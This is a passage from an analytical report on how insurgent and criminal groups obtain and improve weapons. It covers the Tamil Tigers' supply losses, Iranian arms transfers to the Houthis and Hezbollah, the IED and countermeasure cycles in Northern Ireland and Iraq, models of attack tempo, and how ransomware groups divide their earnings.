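The army pushed the LTTE into a shrinking pocket in the north-east and killed Prabhakaran in May 2009. The war had killed somewhere between 70,000 and 100,000 people. Karannagoda told Fish that the LTTE "totally lost their supplies and that turned the war". He had an interest in saying this, since he had commanded the ships that cut off those supplies, but the claim is plausible because the LTTE was fighting a conventional war by then and needed more artillery shells and mortar rounds than it could make.

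But other causes came earlier. Karuna, who commanded the LTTE in the east, defected in March 2004 with thousands of experienced fighters, and the LTTE lost a large recruiting area. The Indian Ocean tsunami that December killed many Sea Tigers and destroyed boats, though estimates of the damage differ. After 2005 a new president committed the government to a military victory, and China supplied money and weapons. *Strategy and Adaptation*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, stresses diplomacy and the armed forces' ability to learn while fighting.

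Povlock puts most of the blame on Prabhakaran's decision to defend all his territory. In earlier years the LTTE had returned to guerrilla warfare when it was losing, and guerrillas use much less ammunition. When India, a major supplier, turned against it in 1987, the LTTE recovered by raiding army depots and buying elsewhere. In 2007 it could not easily do either, because the army was winning, which left less to capture, and the LTTE had no ships to carry new purchases.

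The LTTE kept fighting for 19 months after the last of these freighters sank, partly with ammunition it had stored on the island. With more shells it would surely have lasted longer and killed more soldiers. In 2002 a tired government had accepted a ceasefire on terms that favoured the rebels, and heavier losses might have led to another ceasefire. But the government in power in 2009 had consistently refused to negotiate, and the LTTE had already lost its eastern fighters. Losing the ships probably hastened a defeat that was likely anyway, as long as Prabhakaran insisted on holding ground against a much larger army.

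## Advanced weapons supplied by states

After India turned against them in 1987, the Tamil Tigers had to find, pay for and ship most of the weapons they could not make or capture. A group with a state sponsor avoids much of that work and may receive weapons that no dealer would sell it. Non-state groups therefore get their guided missiles largely from governments. They depend less on governments for drones, explosives and rifles, which they can also buy, capture or assemble themselves.

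### Five well-known transfers

| Group | Weapon | Supplier | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afghan rebels | Stinger shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles | United States, through Pakistan | From 1986 | Shot down Soviet helicopters and planes |
| Provisional IRA | Explosives, machine guns, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles | Libya | 1985–86 | Years of bombings |
| Hezbollah, in Lebanon | Anti-ship missile of Chinese design | Iran | Fired in July 2006 | Damaged an Israeli warship and killed four sailors |
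| Separatists in eastern Ukraine | Buk anti-aircraft system | Russia | July 2014 | Destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, killing 298 people |
| Houthis, in Yemen | Ballistic missiles and long-range drones | Iran | Mainly from about 2018 | Attacks on Saudi Arabia, Israel and shipping |

These transfers are famous because the weapons worked or killed many people, so they don't show how often state-supplied weapons make a difference. Even among them, the effects varied. The IRA used Libyan explosives for years, but there is no confirmed case of it shooting down an aircraft with a Libyan missile. Historians still argue about how much the Stingers hastened the Soviet withdrawal, partly because Soviet pilots adapted by flying higher.

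Hezbollah's missile hit the Israeli ship partly because the navy did not think the group had such a weapon, and the crew had not switched on the ship's missile defences.

The Buk is weaker evidence of what a non-state group can do. International investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade and concluded that it returned to Russia soon after the attack. They never established who operated it, and Russia denies any involvement. If Russian soldiers came with the launcher, the separatists had help from a Russian unit but did not acquire the weapon themselves.

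### How the Houthis moved from finished weapons to parts

The Houthis are a religious and armed movement from northern Yemen. When they seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014, their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, according to The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*. The study is based on about 150 interviews and a database of some 140 seizures. The Houthis have since sent drones as far as 2,600 km.

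Hezbollah advisers began training the Houthis around 2006, before the large weapons deliveries. Small arms were then so common in Yemen that there was little need to import them. Shipments of finished weapons followed, and in January 2013 US and Yemeni forces stopped a boat from Iran carrying rockets and portable anti-aircraft missiles.

From around 2018, the cargoes increasingly contained parts. Components and raw materials made up about 35% of recorded seizures by 2020, and more than 80% of seized items in 2024 and 2025. UN investigators also began to find missiles and drones assembled in Houthi workshops, which they recognised by their poorer workmanship. In 2024, according to Dawn, UN experts attributed the Houthis' rise to "unprecedented" outside military support, particularly from Iran and Hezbollah.

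These figures, like the records of captured narco-submarines, leave out shipments that got through. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, yet The Century Foundation knows of only five captured motors for such missiles, all from one shipment in January 2024. Most motors evidently travelled by routes that patrols missed.

Weapons sent as parts are harder to detect, according to Rob Hunter-Perkins, head of research at Conflict Armament Research, who calls the shipments "DIY kits" in The National's *Houthis expanding weapons cache with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026). Smugglers can also mix the parts with ordinary commercial cargo. But recipients need more skill to assemble and use the parts than to fire a finished missile, so Iranian and Hezbollah advisers have gone to Yemen, and Houthi members have trained in Iran and Lebanon.

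Hezbollah went through a similar change. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, founded the group in 1982 and supplied it with finished rockets for decades. In the 2010s Israel accused Iran of also sending kits to turn unguided rockets into guided ones, and of helping Hezbollah set up workshops for the conversion.

### The cargo announced in July 2025

The best physical evidence comes from one dhow, a traditional cargo boat. The National Resistance Forces, who fight on the side of Yemen's government, stopped it in June 2025 as it sailed from Djibouti to a Houthi port. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, announced the seizure on 16 July in *Yemeni Partners Successfully Interdict Massive Iranian Weapons Shipment Bound for the Houthis* (2025) and put the cargo at more than 750 tons.

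The announcement, which Seapower (2025) reprinted, refers to "hundreds" of advanced missiles, warheads and seekers, the devices that guide a missile to its target. The Century Foundation's more modest list includes at least six anti-ship missiles, more than fifty seekers, over a hundred drone engines and dozens of parts for an anti-aircraft missile. Conflict Armament Research found that the missiles still needed assembly. The announcement could easily give the wrong impression that hundreds of missiles were ready to fire.

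Hindustan Times' *Iran Is Moving to Rearm Its Militia Allies* reports that the searchers found a Farsi manual for cameras that guide anti-aircraft missiles, and an Iranian manufacturer's quality certificate attached to a missile fin. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation baseless, but these documents, together with the parts, make that hard to believe.

According to the National Resistance Forces, which caught the boat, the crew said it had made the same journey twelve times in the previous eighteen months. If so, patrols caught it only on its thirteenth trip. The group had a reason to exaggerate the smuggling, and some earlier trips may have carried harmless goods. Still, the Sana'a Center quotes UN experts as saying the arms embargo is "totally ineffective" unless governments enforce it.

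### What still comes from abroad

The Century Foundation describes what work the Houthis can and can't do, and TRENDS MENA quotes an earlier UN report with a similar account of drones.

| Weapon | Work done in Yemen | Still imported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ballistic and cruise missiles | Bodies, fuel, explosives and assembly | Designs, guidance systems, motors and fins |
| Drones | Assembly and some airframes | Engines and electronics |
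| Landmines | Most of the manufacture | Detonators and chemicals |
| Rifles | Some production, by the Houthis' own account | Parts for at least one model |

An arms expert who examined the main Houthi missiles and drones for The Century Foundation found an Iranian counterpart for each. Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* calls an early Houthi drone virtually identical to an Iranian model. The labels on seized missile parts used Iranian names for the missiles, although the Houthis say they develop their own weapons. The labels also had codes showing which missile each part belonged to.

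Iran in turn depends on other countries for parts. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 missile and drone components seized in the Red Sea. Investigators could link only 5% of them to Iranian production. According to passages quoted in The Jerusalem Post, the components bore the brands of companies based in at least 16 countries and territories, including Iran. The National says that the components not linked to Iranian production came from 16 other countries, but a brand doesn't show where a part was made or who sold it to Iran, and investigators have found counterfeits.

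The Houthis are trying to make more of their weapons themselves. Between July and October 2025, the authorities in Aden stopped dozens of shipments that included computer-controlled lathes, welding robots and machines for making circuit boards. One shipment filled 44 containers. With this equipment the group could make more airframes and simple parts, but it would probably still have to import chips and the components that are hardest to make.

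### How well the weapons worked

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) gives Israel's figures for 101 ballistic missiles that the Houthis fired at the country between September 2024 and early July 2025. Israel intercepted 57, another 38 failed, and four struck. If these figures are right, more than a third of the missiles failed without being intercepted.

The Houthis did better against easier targets. They sank two merchant ships in July 2025, and the UN panel says traffic through the Suez Canal fell by 70% because of the danger to shipping. They also used Iranian anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down as many as 25 American surveillance drones, worth over $750 million in total. This narrowed the gap with states, but only to a limited extent, because the group could make a strait too dangerous for most shipping companies but could not defeat the navies that patrolled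 it.

Air strikes reduced the Houthis' attacks only for a while. In spring 2025 the United States carried out more than 800 strikes in two months and estimated that missile launches had dropped sharply. Military experts from several countries told the UN panel that the strikes had a limited effect on Houthi capabilities. Both assessments could be true, because a group may fire less while under attack and recover later. The panel's confidential sources said the loss of stored weapons hurt the Houthis most and the strikes also killed skilled workers, but the group kept the knowledge needed to build more weapons. The panel could not check the damage itself because it had no arms expert that year and could not enter Houthi territory.

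### Hamas and the rockets made in Gaza

Hamas, which took control of Gaza in 2007, relied more on foreign know-how than on foreign hardware. Its first rockets, in 2001, flew only a few kilometres. Iran later smuggled in some finished rockets and taught Hamas engineers to make better ones. Local production became more important after Egypt closed most of the smuggling tunnels in the 2010s, and by 2014 Hamas could fire rockets beyond Tel Aviv.

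These rockets had no guidance systems, so they could threaten a city but not reliably hit a particular building. Israel intercepted most of those heading for populated areas. With training, Hamas greatly increased its rockets' range using materials available in Gaza, but it did not match the precision of the missiles that Iran supplied to Hezbollah and the Houthis.

### What sponsors hold back

States usually withhold some weapons from the groups they sponsor. The United States had been arming the Afghan rebels for years before it sent them Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. American officials worried that the Soviet Union would retaliate against Pakistan, and that Soviet engineers or terrorists would get hold of the missiles. After the war, the CIA spent years buying back unused Stingers, often for far more than they had originally cost.

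As far as anyone knows, no government has given a non-state group a nuclear weapon, and the A.Q. Khan network's known customers for nuclear technology were states. Syria's former government had a large chemical arsenal and relied on Hezbollah's fighters in its civil war, but there is no confirmed case of it giving Hezbollah chemical weapons. Governments probably hold back because they fear retaliation. A government can deny sending rifles, or the roadside bombs that Iran supplied to militias in Iraq, and expect a limited response. If a group used a nuclear weapon, the victim would try hard to find out who had supplied it.

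A sponsor also can't be sure when a group will use the weapons it receives. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Hezbollah opened fire on Israel within days. The Houthis, whom Iran had also armed, played only a small part in the war that spring. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch of Israeli defence intelligence, describes Iran's relationship with the Houthis as "strategic cooperation" rather than patronage.

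Weapons supplied to one group can also reach others. The South24 Center summarises UN findings that the Houthis cooperate with al-Shabaab, a jihadist group in Somalia, on smuggling and training, and that Somali forces have seized explosives and drones coming from Yemen. The Century Foundation reports that the Houthis and their affiliates sell surplus guns in Somalia for profit. These guns matter less to Iran than missiles would, but a sponsor that gives away its best weapons has to expect some to reach people it did not choose.

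It is hard to tell whether Iran deliberately withholds from the Houthis the ability to make missile motors and guidance systems. Their dependence gives Iran influence over them. But these parts are hard to make anywhere, and Iran could not hand over a complete production line for electronics that it buys abroad.

### Looted arsenals and open markets

State gifts are only one source of advanced weapons, and some groups have gained a great deal from captured ones. Libyan militias emptied government depots in 2011, and shoulder-fired missiles from the depots reached other countries. The Islamic State captured some 2,300 armoured vehicles when it took Mosul in 2014, by the Iraqi prime minister's count. The Houthis seized Scud ballistic missiles from the Yemeni army before they came to rely mainly on Iranian models. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies by Terrorist Organizations*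 (Siboni and Tsipsis, 2025) also lists theft, surplus stocks and the copying of captured equipment among the ways military technology spreads, though its evidence for several examples is thin.

Non-state groups also rely on the open market, where the Islamic State bought its drones and many of its chemicals. Of the Houthi goods that The Century Foundation recorded from 2021 to 2025, 35% originated in China, mostly components and raw materials, and 21% in Iran.

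Non-state groups may get more weapons from markets and looting than from gifts by states, but markets and looting matter less for guided missiles. Captured missiles also run out, because looters usually get no factory, spare parts or instructors. The Houthis began their missile campaign with looted Scuds, had probably used them up by mid-2017, and continued with Iranian designs and parts.

### The pagers and the loss of Syria

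In 2024 Hezbollah suffered two very different losses because it depended on outsiders. One involved pagers, which the group had adopted because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. On 17 September 2024 thousands of these pagers exploded across Lebanon, and the next day some of its walkie-talkies exploded too. The blasts killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the devices and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies. Israel's prime minister acknowledged the operation that November.

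Iran did not supply the pagers, so they are evidence about the risk of buying from outsiders rather than the risk of relying on a state sponsor. But missile kits could carry a similar risk, because they contain parts from many countries, including counterfeits, and the people assembling them may have no good way to check each part.

Hezbollah then lost its main land supply route when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024. His government had let Iran move weapons across Syria to Lebanon. Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, admitted the loss within a week. The group had done nothing at the time to cause the loss, and it had no comparable land route to use instead, since Lebanon's only other land border is with Israel.

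The Jerusalem Post's *Iran weapons smuggling to Hezbollah through Syria divides Israeli officials* reports that Syria's new government has mostly curbed Iranian weapons smuggling to Hezbollah, and cites Israeli military sources who saw no recent rise. But Shafaq News' *Israel says it struck Hezbollah-bound arms in Janta* (2026) shows that Israel still believes some weapons get through, and Israel National News' *Supposed ceasefire* (2026) reports a significant increase in Iranian attempts. Attempts could well have increased even if fewer succeed.

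### Iranian supply in late 2026

Iran was still supplying both groups in the autumn of 2026, despite months of war with the United States and Israel. Its shipments to the Houthis had continued under bombardment. The Maritime Executive's *Iranian Smuggling to the Houthis Continues* (2026) describes a dhow carrying medical supplies and materials for making drones, which left Bandar Abbas on 12 March, after attacks on naval vessels there. The Stimson Center gives the same departure date and destination for a vessel carrying medicines and copper wire, with no known missile parts. The two accounts probably describe the same boat, in which case its cargo had less military value than the first account suggests.

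A flight in July was more important. Ya Libnan's *Iran flew IRGC commanders, missile gear to Yemen’s Houthis* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says that a plane from Tehran arrived in Yemen on 13 July carrying gold, equipment for missiles and drones, and between 10 and 21 members of the Revolutionary Guards, who came partly to provide training on new missile systems. A Houthi official who was on board called this a fabrication, but two of Reuters' four sources were Iranian, which makes the report more credible than if it had come only from the group's enemies.

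The transfer also helped start a new round of fighting. Saudi-aligned forces bombed the runway at Sana'a to stop the plane from landing, and the Houthis responded by blockading Saudi Arabia and attacking its oil tankers. Mint's *Iran is giving Houthis targeting and intelligence for attacks on Saudi Arabia* reports that by October the Houthis controlled the Yemeni side of the strait at the entrance to the Red Sea, and Iran was helping them choose targets. Most of the information about Iranian help comes from people briefed on intelligence from the Houthis' enemies. The attacks themselves are not in doubt, and on 25 November the group claimed new strikes on Riyadh's financial district and a Saudi refinery, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran War Updates* (2026).

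The United States is now trying to cut off Iran's own suppliers. Gulf News' *US-Israel-Iran war* reports that on 11 November Central Command announced an effort to stop the Revolutionary Guards from moving weapons and technology overland or across the Caspian Sea, in addition to a naval blockade. Since Iran relies heavily on foreign components, the effort could eventually reduce what the Houthis receive, but they may have enough parts stockpiled to delay the effect for months.

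Hezbollah is in a worse position. Lebanon's government declared the group's military activities illegal in March 2026. The Times of Israel's *Lebanese army arrests three accused of smuggling explosives from Syria* (2026) reports that the authorities seized 264 kg of explosives in November, a month after seizing another half a ton. Both amounts are tiny compared with the 750 tons on the Houthi-bound dhow. The Times of Israel's *Hezbollah rearming for possible renewed conflict with Israel, Lebanese sources say* reports that Iran has sent the group tens of millions of dollars for its military, but that the group has not yet rebuilt its stocks. Iran can evidently still get money to Hezbollah more easily than missiles, which may be why the group is concentrating on explosives and small drones that it can build in Lebanon.

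## Improvised bombs and the measures against them

A group that can't get missiles can usually still make bombs. Soldiers call these bombs improvised explosive devices, or IEDs. The British Army first used the term for bombs planted by the Provisional IRA, according to Grey Dynamics' *Barrack Busters*. An army can jam the signal that sets off a bomb, put more armour on its vehicles, or catch the people who make and plant the bombs. The bombers then change the trigger, the position or the bomb itself. This cycle went on for decades in Northern Ireland and moved much faster in Iraq.

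### Northern Ireland

The IRA's bombing campaign against British rule ran from about 1970 to 1997. Most of its early bombs had timers, or wires that a hidden bomber used to set them off. Others were booby traps, some meant for the soldiers who came to disarm them. About twenty British bomb disposal operators died in the conflict, most in the first few years. In 1972 the army began using a remote-controlled robot so that its operators could stay farther from the bombs.

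The same year, the IRA began setting off bombs by radio, which left no wire for soldiers to find and follow. The army started jamming the signals, the IRA changed them, and the army extended its jamming to cover the new ones. The two sides repeated this cycle over the next twenty years. Bombers who could not beat the jamming sometimes went back to wires, especially in the countryside near the Irish border.

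The army kept its jamming methods secret, so it is hard to say how long each advantage lasted. But jamming never made radio triggers useless. On 27 August 1979, seven years after the triggers first appeared, two radio-controlled bombs killed 18 soldiers near Warrenpoint, the army's worst loss of the conflict.

The IRA relied on a small group of specialists, who could work on the same problems for years. They also developed its mortars, and from the mid-1980s they had explosives from Libya. The British army retained its experience too. *The development of the British approach to IED disposal in Northern Ireland*, a thesis with a case study of every incident that killed a bomb disposal operator, credits the disposal teams' success to "outthinking the bombers" and describes how the army turned its lessons into formal rules.

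### Iraq

The first fatal IED attack on American troops in Iraq came on 29 March 2003, nine days after the invasion began. A bomb in a taxi killed four soldiers at a checkpoint, along with the driver and a passing cyclist. There were over 81,000 IED attacks in the next four and a half years, according to *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (Atkinson, 2007), the first article in a Washington Post series based on more than 140 interviews.

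The number of bombs roughly doubled each year. *There was a two-year learning curve* (2007), another article in the series, describes attacks rising towards 15 a day in 2004. There were about 30 a day by 2005, 50 in January 2006 and about 100 in 2007, although the last two figures include bombs that troops found before they went off.

US forces responded to each kind of bomb, but slowly.

| Bombers' method | American countermeasure | How long the method kept its advantage |
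| --- | --- | --- |
| Roadside bombs against thinly armoured vehicles, from 2003 | Makeshift armour, then factory-made armour | Up to two years |
| Radio triggers | 14 types of jammer | More than two years |
| Bombs buried under the road, common after August 2005 | Heavy vehicles designed to withstand blasts from below | About two years |
| Bombs that pierce armour, spreading by 2006 | Extra armour and raids on suppliers | At least until 2007 |

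These durations are approximate, because each countermeasure reached some units long before others and the older types of bomb stayed in use. Jamming took especially long to work. The Pentagon spent more than $3 billion on jammers, some of which also blocked American radios. Yet in early 2006, according to *If you don't go after the network* (2007), also by Atkinson, 70% of the bombs in some areas were still radio-controlled. The jammers sent to Iraq had to be mounted on vehicles, so they did not protect soldiers on foot patrol.

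Armour had a clearer effect, until bombers began burying bombs under roads. On 3 August 2005 a buried bomb near Haditha destroyed a 26-ton armoured carrier and killed 14 Marines. Atkinson writes in *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (2007) that bombers and American analysts drew the same lesson from the attack. In the Marines' part of western Iraq, attacks with buried bombs rose from a few a month to about four a day within a year. By early summer 2007, buried bombs were killing more American troops than all other roadside bombs combined.

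Casualties per bomb still fell steadily over these years, but the number of bombs grew faster. IEDs had killed nearly 500 American troops by August 2005 and about 2,000 by September 2007, almost two-thirds of the 3,100 American combat deaths by then. Including the wounded, American casualties from the bombs had reached 21,200. Iraqis suffered at least as badly, with an estimated 11,000 civilian casualties in the first half of 2007 alone.

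### State-made components

Some of the armour-piercing bombs contained parts from outside Iraq. Burkean Reflections' *Fighting Roadside Bombs* (2007), a blog post that quotes Atkinson, attributes more than 250 American deaths to this type of bomb and says it reached insurgents through an Iranian supply line. Iran denied supplying it. Salon (2007) reported in January that insurgents were using more of these bombs and that they could pierce almost any armour.

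As with the Houthis' missiles, a state did the difficult manufacturing and the group did the rest. But judging by the number of deaths, these parts seem to have mattered less than people thought at the time. If bombs made with them had killed about 250 Americans by the autumn of 2007, that was roughly one in eight IED deaths. Buried bombs, which Atkinson calls a speciality of Sunni insurgents and which needed no Iranian parts, killed far more.

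### One team and many cells

A senior US defence official told Atkinson that at least 160 insurgent cells were financing, making and planting bombs in Iraq. If those cells were responsible for all the bombs of 2007, each averaged about four a week. Police in Northern Ireland recorded about 16,000 bombings and attempted bombings by all sides between 1969 and 2003, or about nine a week for the whole territory. Iraqi insurgents therefore had around 75 times as many chances a week to find out what worked as bombers in Northern Ireland had.

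The difference in numbers probably explains much of the difference in pace. Like Colombia's submarine builders, Iraqi cells could copy each other's successes, and the loss of one cell did not stop the rest. The IRA had to be more careful, because it could lose years of experience if one skilled engineer was arrested.

Iraqi bombers also started from a better position. The United States disbanded the Iraqi army in May 2003, which left many trained soldiers without work in a country full of unguarded munitions. Radio triggers were already thirty years old, so Iraqi insurgents only had to adopt them. They were fast partly because they were copying, so their speed doesn't prove that many competing cells invent faster than one good team.

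### What JIEDDO cost

The Pentagon set up the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) in 2006 to lead its work against roadside bombs. JIEDDO and the task forces before it had spent nearly $10 billion by September 2007, about $120,000 for every attack in Iraq up to then. *Warfighter Support* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, puts the total appropriated to JIEDDO by 2010 at over $17 billion. Other parts of the Pentagon had spent at least $1.5 billion more, plus $22.7 billion on blast-resistant vehicles, for a total of at least $41 billion. GAO's later *Warfighter Support* (2012) puts JIEDDO's share at over $18 billion.

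Some of the money went to ideas that never had much chance of working. The Pentagon spent more than $2 million training honeybees to stick out their tongues when they smelled explosives, until an analysis found the bees unreliable. The general in charge also questioned how a platoon would manage them.

GAO found that JIEDDO had no reliable way to tell whether it was succeeding. Soldiers in combat had little time to collect data, and staff often did not keep the records that an evaluation would need. In one case, analysts compared the number of bomb incidents before and after JIEDDO introduced a measure meant to reduce them, and found that incidents had risen in the areas that used it. The rise could have had other causes, but JIEDDO did not investigate. Officials told GAO that they had not analysed the data because the data would not demonstrate effectiveness.

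JIEDDO's later record was somewhat better. Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016) reports that a Pentagon inspector general examined 95 projects run by JIEDDO's successor between 2012 and 2015. The inspector general found that the agency had made decisions on eight of them, costing $112.5 million, without properly assessing them.

Attacks in Iraq fell sharply after 2007. The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* partly credits better jammers and quotes the journalist Noah Shachtman, who wrote that IEDs had become "relics" in much of Iraq by the summer of 2007. That date is too early for the country as a whole, since US forces recorded more than 3,000 bombs in each of May and June. *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) describes a House of Representatives report that gave JIEDDO's work less credit than the surge of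 American troops, the Sunni tribes in Anbar province who turned against the insurgents, and a ceasefire by the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr.

The House explanation fits the evidence better, because attacks of all kinds declined, including those that no jammer could have stopped. Jammers and armour surely saved many lives while the bombing lasted, but they did not end it.

### The progress curve

JIEDDO also paid for research into whether the timing of attacks followed a pattern. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) published a formula in the journal *Science* for how attacks speed up during a conflict. It is a progress curve, of the kind that economists use to describe how factories get faster with practice:

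τₙ = τ₁ × n⁻ᵇ

Here τ₁ is the first interval between attacks, τₙ is the nth, and b sets how quickly the intervals shrink. If b is 0.5 and the first interval is 80 days, the fourth is 40 days, the sixteenth is 20 and the sixty-fourth is 10, so the interval halves each time n quadruples. The intervals stay the same if b is zero and get longer if b is negative.

The preprint, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011), describes the data for Afghanistan and Iraq. Johnson, a physicist, and his colleagues used public records of coalition deaths to list, for each province, every day on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier. They fitted the curve to the intervals between those days. They left out attacks that killed no soldiers, because these happened almost daily, and attacks that killed only civilians. The *Science* version added data on terrorist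 groups worldwide.

In the preprint, the intervals between fatal days tended to shrink faster in provinces where the first interval was long. The fitted relation was b = 0.91 × log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25, where b is the rate of speeding up and τ₁ is the first interval in days, so the first interval alone was enough to predict the rest. A first interval of 80 days gives a b of about 0.48, and one of 300 days gives about 1. Oddly, the relation also implies that a province's interval should be about 24 days by roughly the thirteenth fatal day, whatever its first interval.

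Part of this may be a statistical side effect. When data are noisy, a fitted line that is too steep usually also starts too high, which by itself links τ₁ to b. But Johnson and colleagues left each province out of the fit before predicting it, and their predictions for three Afghan provinces were quite close over periods of up to several years. Their worst predictions were only of the right order of magnitude. Johnson called the result an estimate, according to WYSO's *Math can predict insurgent attacks, physicist says* (2011).

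Johnson and colleagues explain the curve by picturing a race between insurgents and soldiers. After each fatal day, the insurgents' lead goes up or down by one step, as if by coin toss. After n tosses, the typical distance from the start is the square root of n, and if a bigger lead means more frequent fatal days, b is 0.5. The value of b would be 1 if the insurgents met no effective response and gained a step every time, and near zero if the army cancelled every gain at once. After the surge in Iraq, the intervals between fatal days grew longer, so b was negative even though there were more troops to attack.

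### Why faster attacks need not mean better bombs

Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* presented the result as a learning curve. However, the formula contains nothing about the weapons, so the curve would look the same whether intervals shrank because the bombs had improved or because more people were planting them.

Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, studied 910 groups that were active between 1968 and 2008. The median time between a group's first and second attacks was 124 days. The median wait for the next attack fell to 35 days after the twelfth attack and 21 days after the twenty-fifth. The attacks did not become deadlier, though. Groups killed an average of 6.7 people in their first fatal attack, while groups that had carried out more than 100 attacks killed an average of 5.1.

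Clauset and Gleditsch attribute the increasing pace of attacks to the group's growth. Attacks bring in recruits, who form new cells, and the cells work in parallel, so the group attacks more often even if each cell takes as long as before. They object that nobody can measure the "lead" in Johnson's race, whereas a group's size can be measured, at least in principle. Their own size data were crude, since experts had only placed each group within a factor of ten and may have judged busy groups to be large. But growth explains well why attacks became more frequent without becoming deadlier. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) later compared the two models and noted that neither predicts how performance changes along with timing.

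The same curve fits attacks by a state. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) applied it to US drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen and attributed the acceleration to growing resources, which could grow that fast only for short periods. Figures from Iraq support this explanation, because attacks became about seven times as frequent between 2004 and 2007 while casualties per bomb fell. The bombers were certainly learning, but the overall pace of their attacks is weak evidence of how much they learned.

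### How skill passed between groups

*Sharing the Dragon's Teeth* (RAND, 2007) examined 11 groups in the Middle East, South America and Southeast Asia. In the southern Philippines, the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah taught local militants to detonate bombs remotely and to booby-trap them against bomb disposal teams. RAND believes this helped them carry out more attacks between 2003 and 2005. In return, Jemaah Islamiyah's members got places to hide.

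RAND also found that the Provisional IRA had trained the FARC in remote detonation, mortars and guerrilla tactics, in a zone of south-western Colombia from which the government had withdrawn its troops. The FARC became better at fighting in cities. The IRA reportedly received cash and could test its own weapons in the zone, which was much harder in Ireland. Grey Dynamics says the visitors included the IRA's leading explosives engineer and its mortar expert. Colombia arrested three Irishmen in 2001, who said they had come to observe the peace process. A judge acquitted them of training the FARC, but an appeal court convicted them.

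The groups in these cases had little ideology in common, and Brian Jackson, a RAND researcher, said that mutual benefit usually mattered more than shared goals. Both exchanges needed instructors who could travel and a place to teach undisturbed, as one would expect if much of the skill was tacit. Less formal copying may not require either. Johnson and colleagues suspect that insurgents in different Afghan provinces, and even in Iraq and Afghanistan, copied each other's successful tactics because they faced the same army with the same vehicles.

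### Improvement in one kind of weapon

The bombers mostly learned, and taught each other, how to get explosives close to a target and set them off at the right moment. They became very good at this under pressure. But a cell whose radio triggers have stopped working needs a replacement within days, and the quickest solution is another kind of trigger. Years of such pressure produced bombs that could get past jammers and destroy armoured vehicles, but did not bring the bombers any closer to building an aircraft or a guided missile.

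The new trigger was often simpler than the one it replaced. IRA bombers went back to detonating bombs by wire. In Afghanistan, insurgents relied on crude bombs that went off when somebody stepped on or drove over them. The jammers that had helped in Iraq were useless against these bombs because there was no signal to jam. GAO told Congress in October 2009 that IED incidents had increased significantly in Afghanistan while declining in Iraq.

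A bomb's sophistication was also only loosely related to its effect. The IRA did some of its greatest financial damage with truck bombs in the City of London in 1992 and 1993. Those bombs caused hundreds of millions of pounds of damage because they were large and exploded next to expensive buildings, and the group's twenty years of work on beating army jammers contributed very little.

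## How ransomware groups divide and develop their work

Ransomware groups do nearly all their work on computers, so they don't need workshops, ships or explosives. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that only the attackers' key can restore them. Many groups also steal the data first and threaten to publish it, in case the victim has good backups. Together, ransomware groups collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and three large leaks of internal records show how they spend some of it.

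### Who earns what

A core group writes and maintains the ransomware and runs the websites where victims negotiate and pay. The group leases it to affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks in return for a share of the ransom. An affiliate can break into a company's network or buy access from a broker who has already done so. Negotiators then bargain with the victim, and launderers disguise where the money came from.

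Because Bitcoin payments are public, researchers can see how a ransom is divided. In *Money Over Morals* (2023), Gray, Cable and colleagues examined 32 addresses that had received ransoms for Conti, one of the largest groups of 2020 and 2021. At 17 of them, the money was immediately split by an exact percentage. The table combines their results with pay figures from leaked chats.

| Role | Pay | Group |
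| --- | --- | --- |
| Core group | 5–40% of the ransom, most often 20% | Conti |
| Affiliate | The rest, most often 80% | Conti |
| Negotiator | 0.5–1% of the ransom | Conti |
| Main programmer | 10% of the ransom | Black Basta |
| Ordinary programmer or tester | Usually $1,000–2,000 a month | Conti |

Affiliates probably get the largest share because they do the break-ins and can switch to a rival group. Ryuk, from which Conti grew, most often kept 35%, so the core group's share seems to have shrunk.

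Access to victims' networks costs little compared with the ransoms. @IT, a Japanese technology site, reports that the analysis company Chainalysis traced at least $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025, less than 2% of the ransoms it traced that year. Payments to brokers tended to rise about 30 days before ransom payments did.

No reliable figure exists for the launderers' share. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, but that total covers every kind of crime. Many of Conti's members did not use professional launderers and sent their pay to regulated exchanges that check customers' identities.

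### The leaks

Conti declared support for Russia on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion of Ukraine began. Two days later, a Ukrainian researcher started publishing the group's internal chats, including more than 168,000 messages from its main server. Gray and colleagues give good reasons to think the messages are genuine. Gaps in the logs match times when the authorities disrupted the group, and Bitcoin addresses in the chats had received money from addresses that researchers had already linked to Conti.

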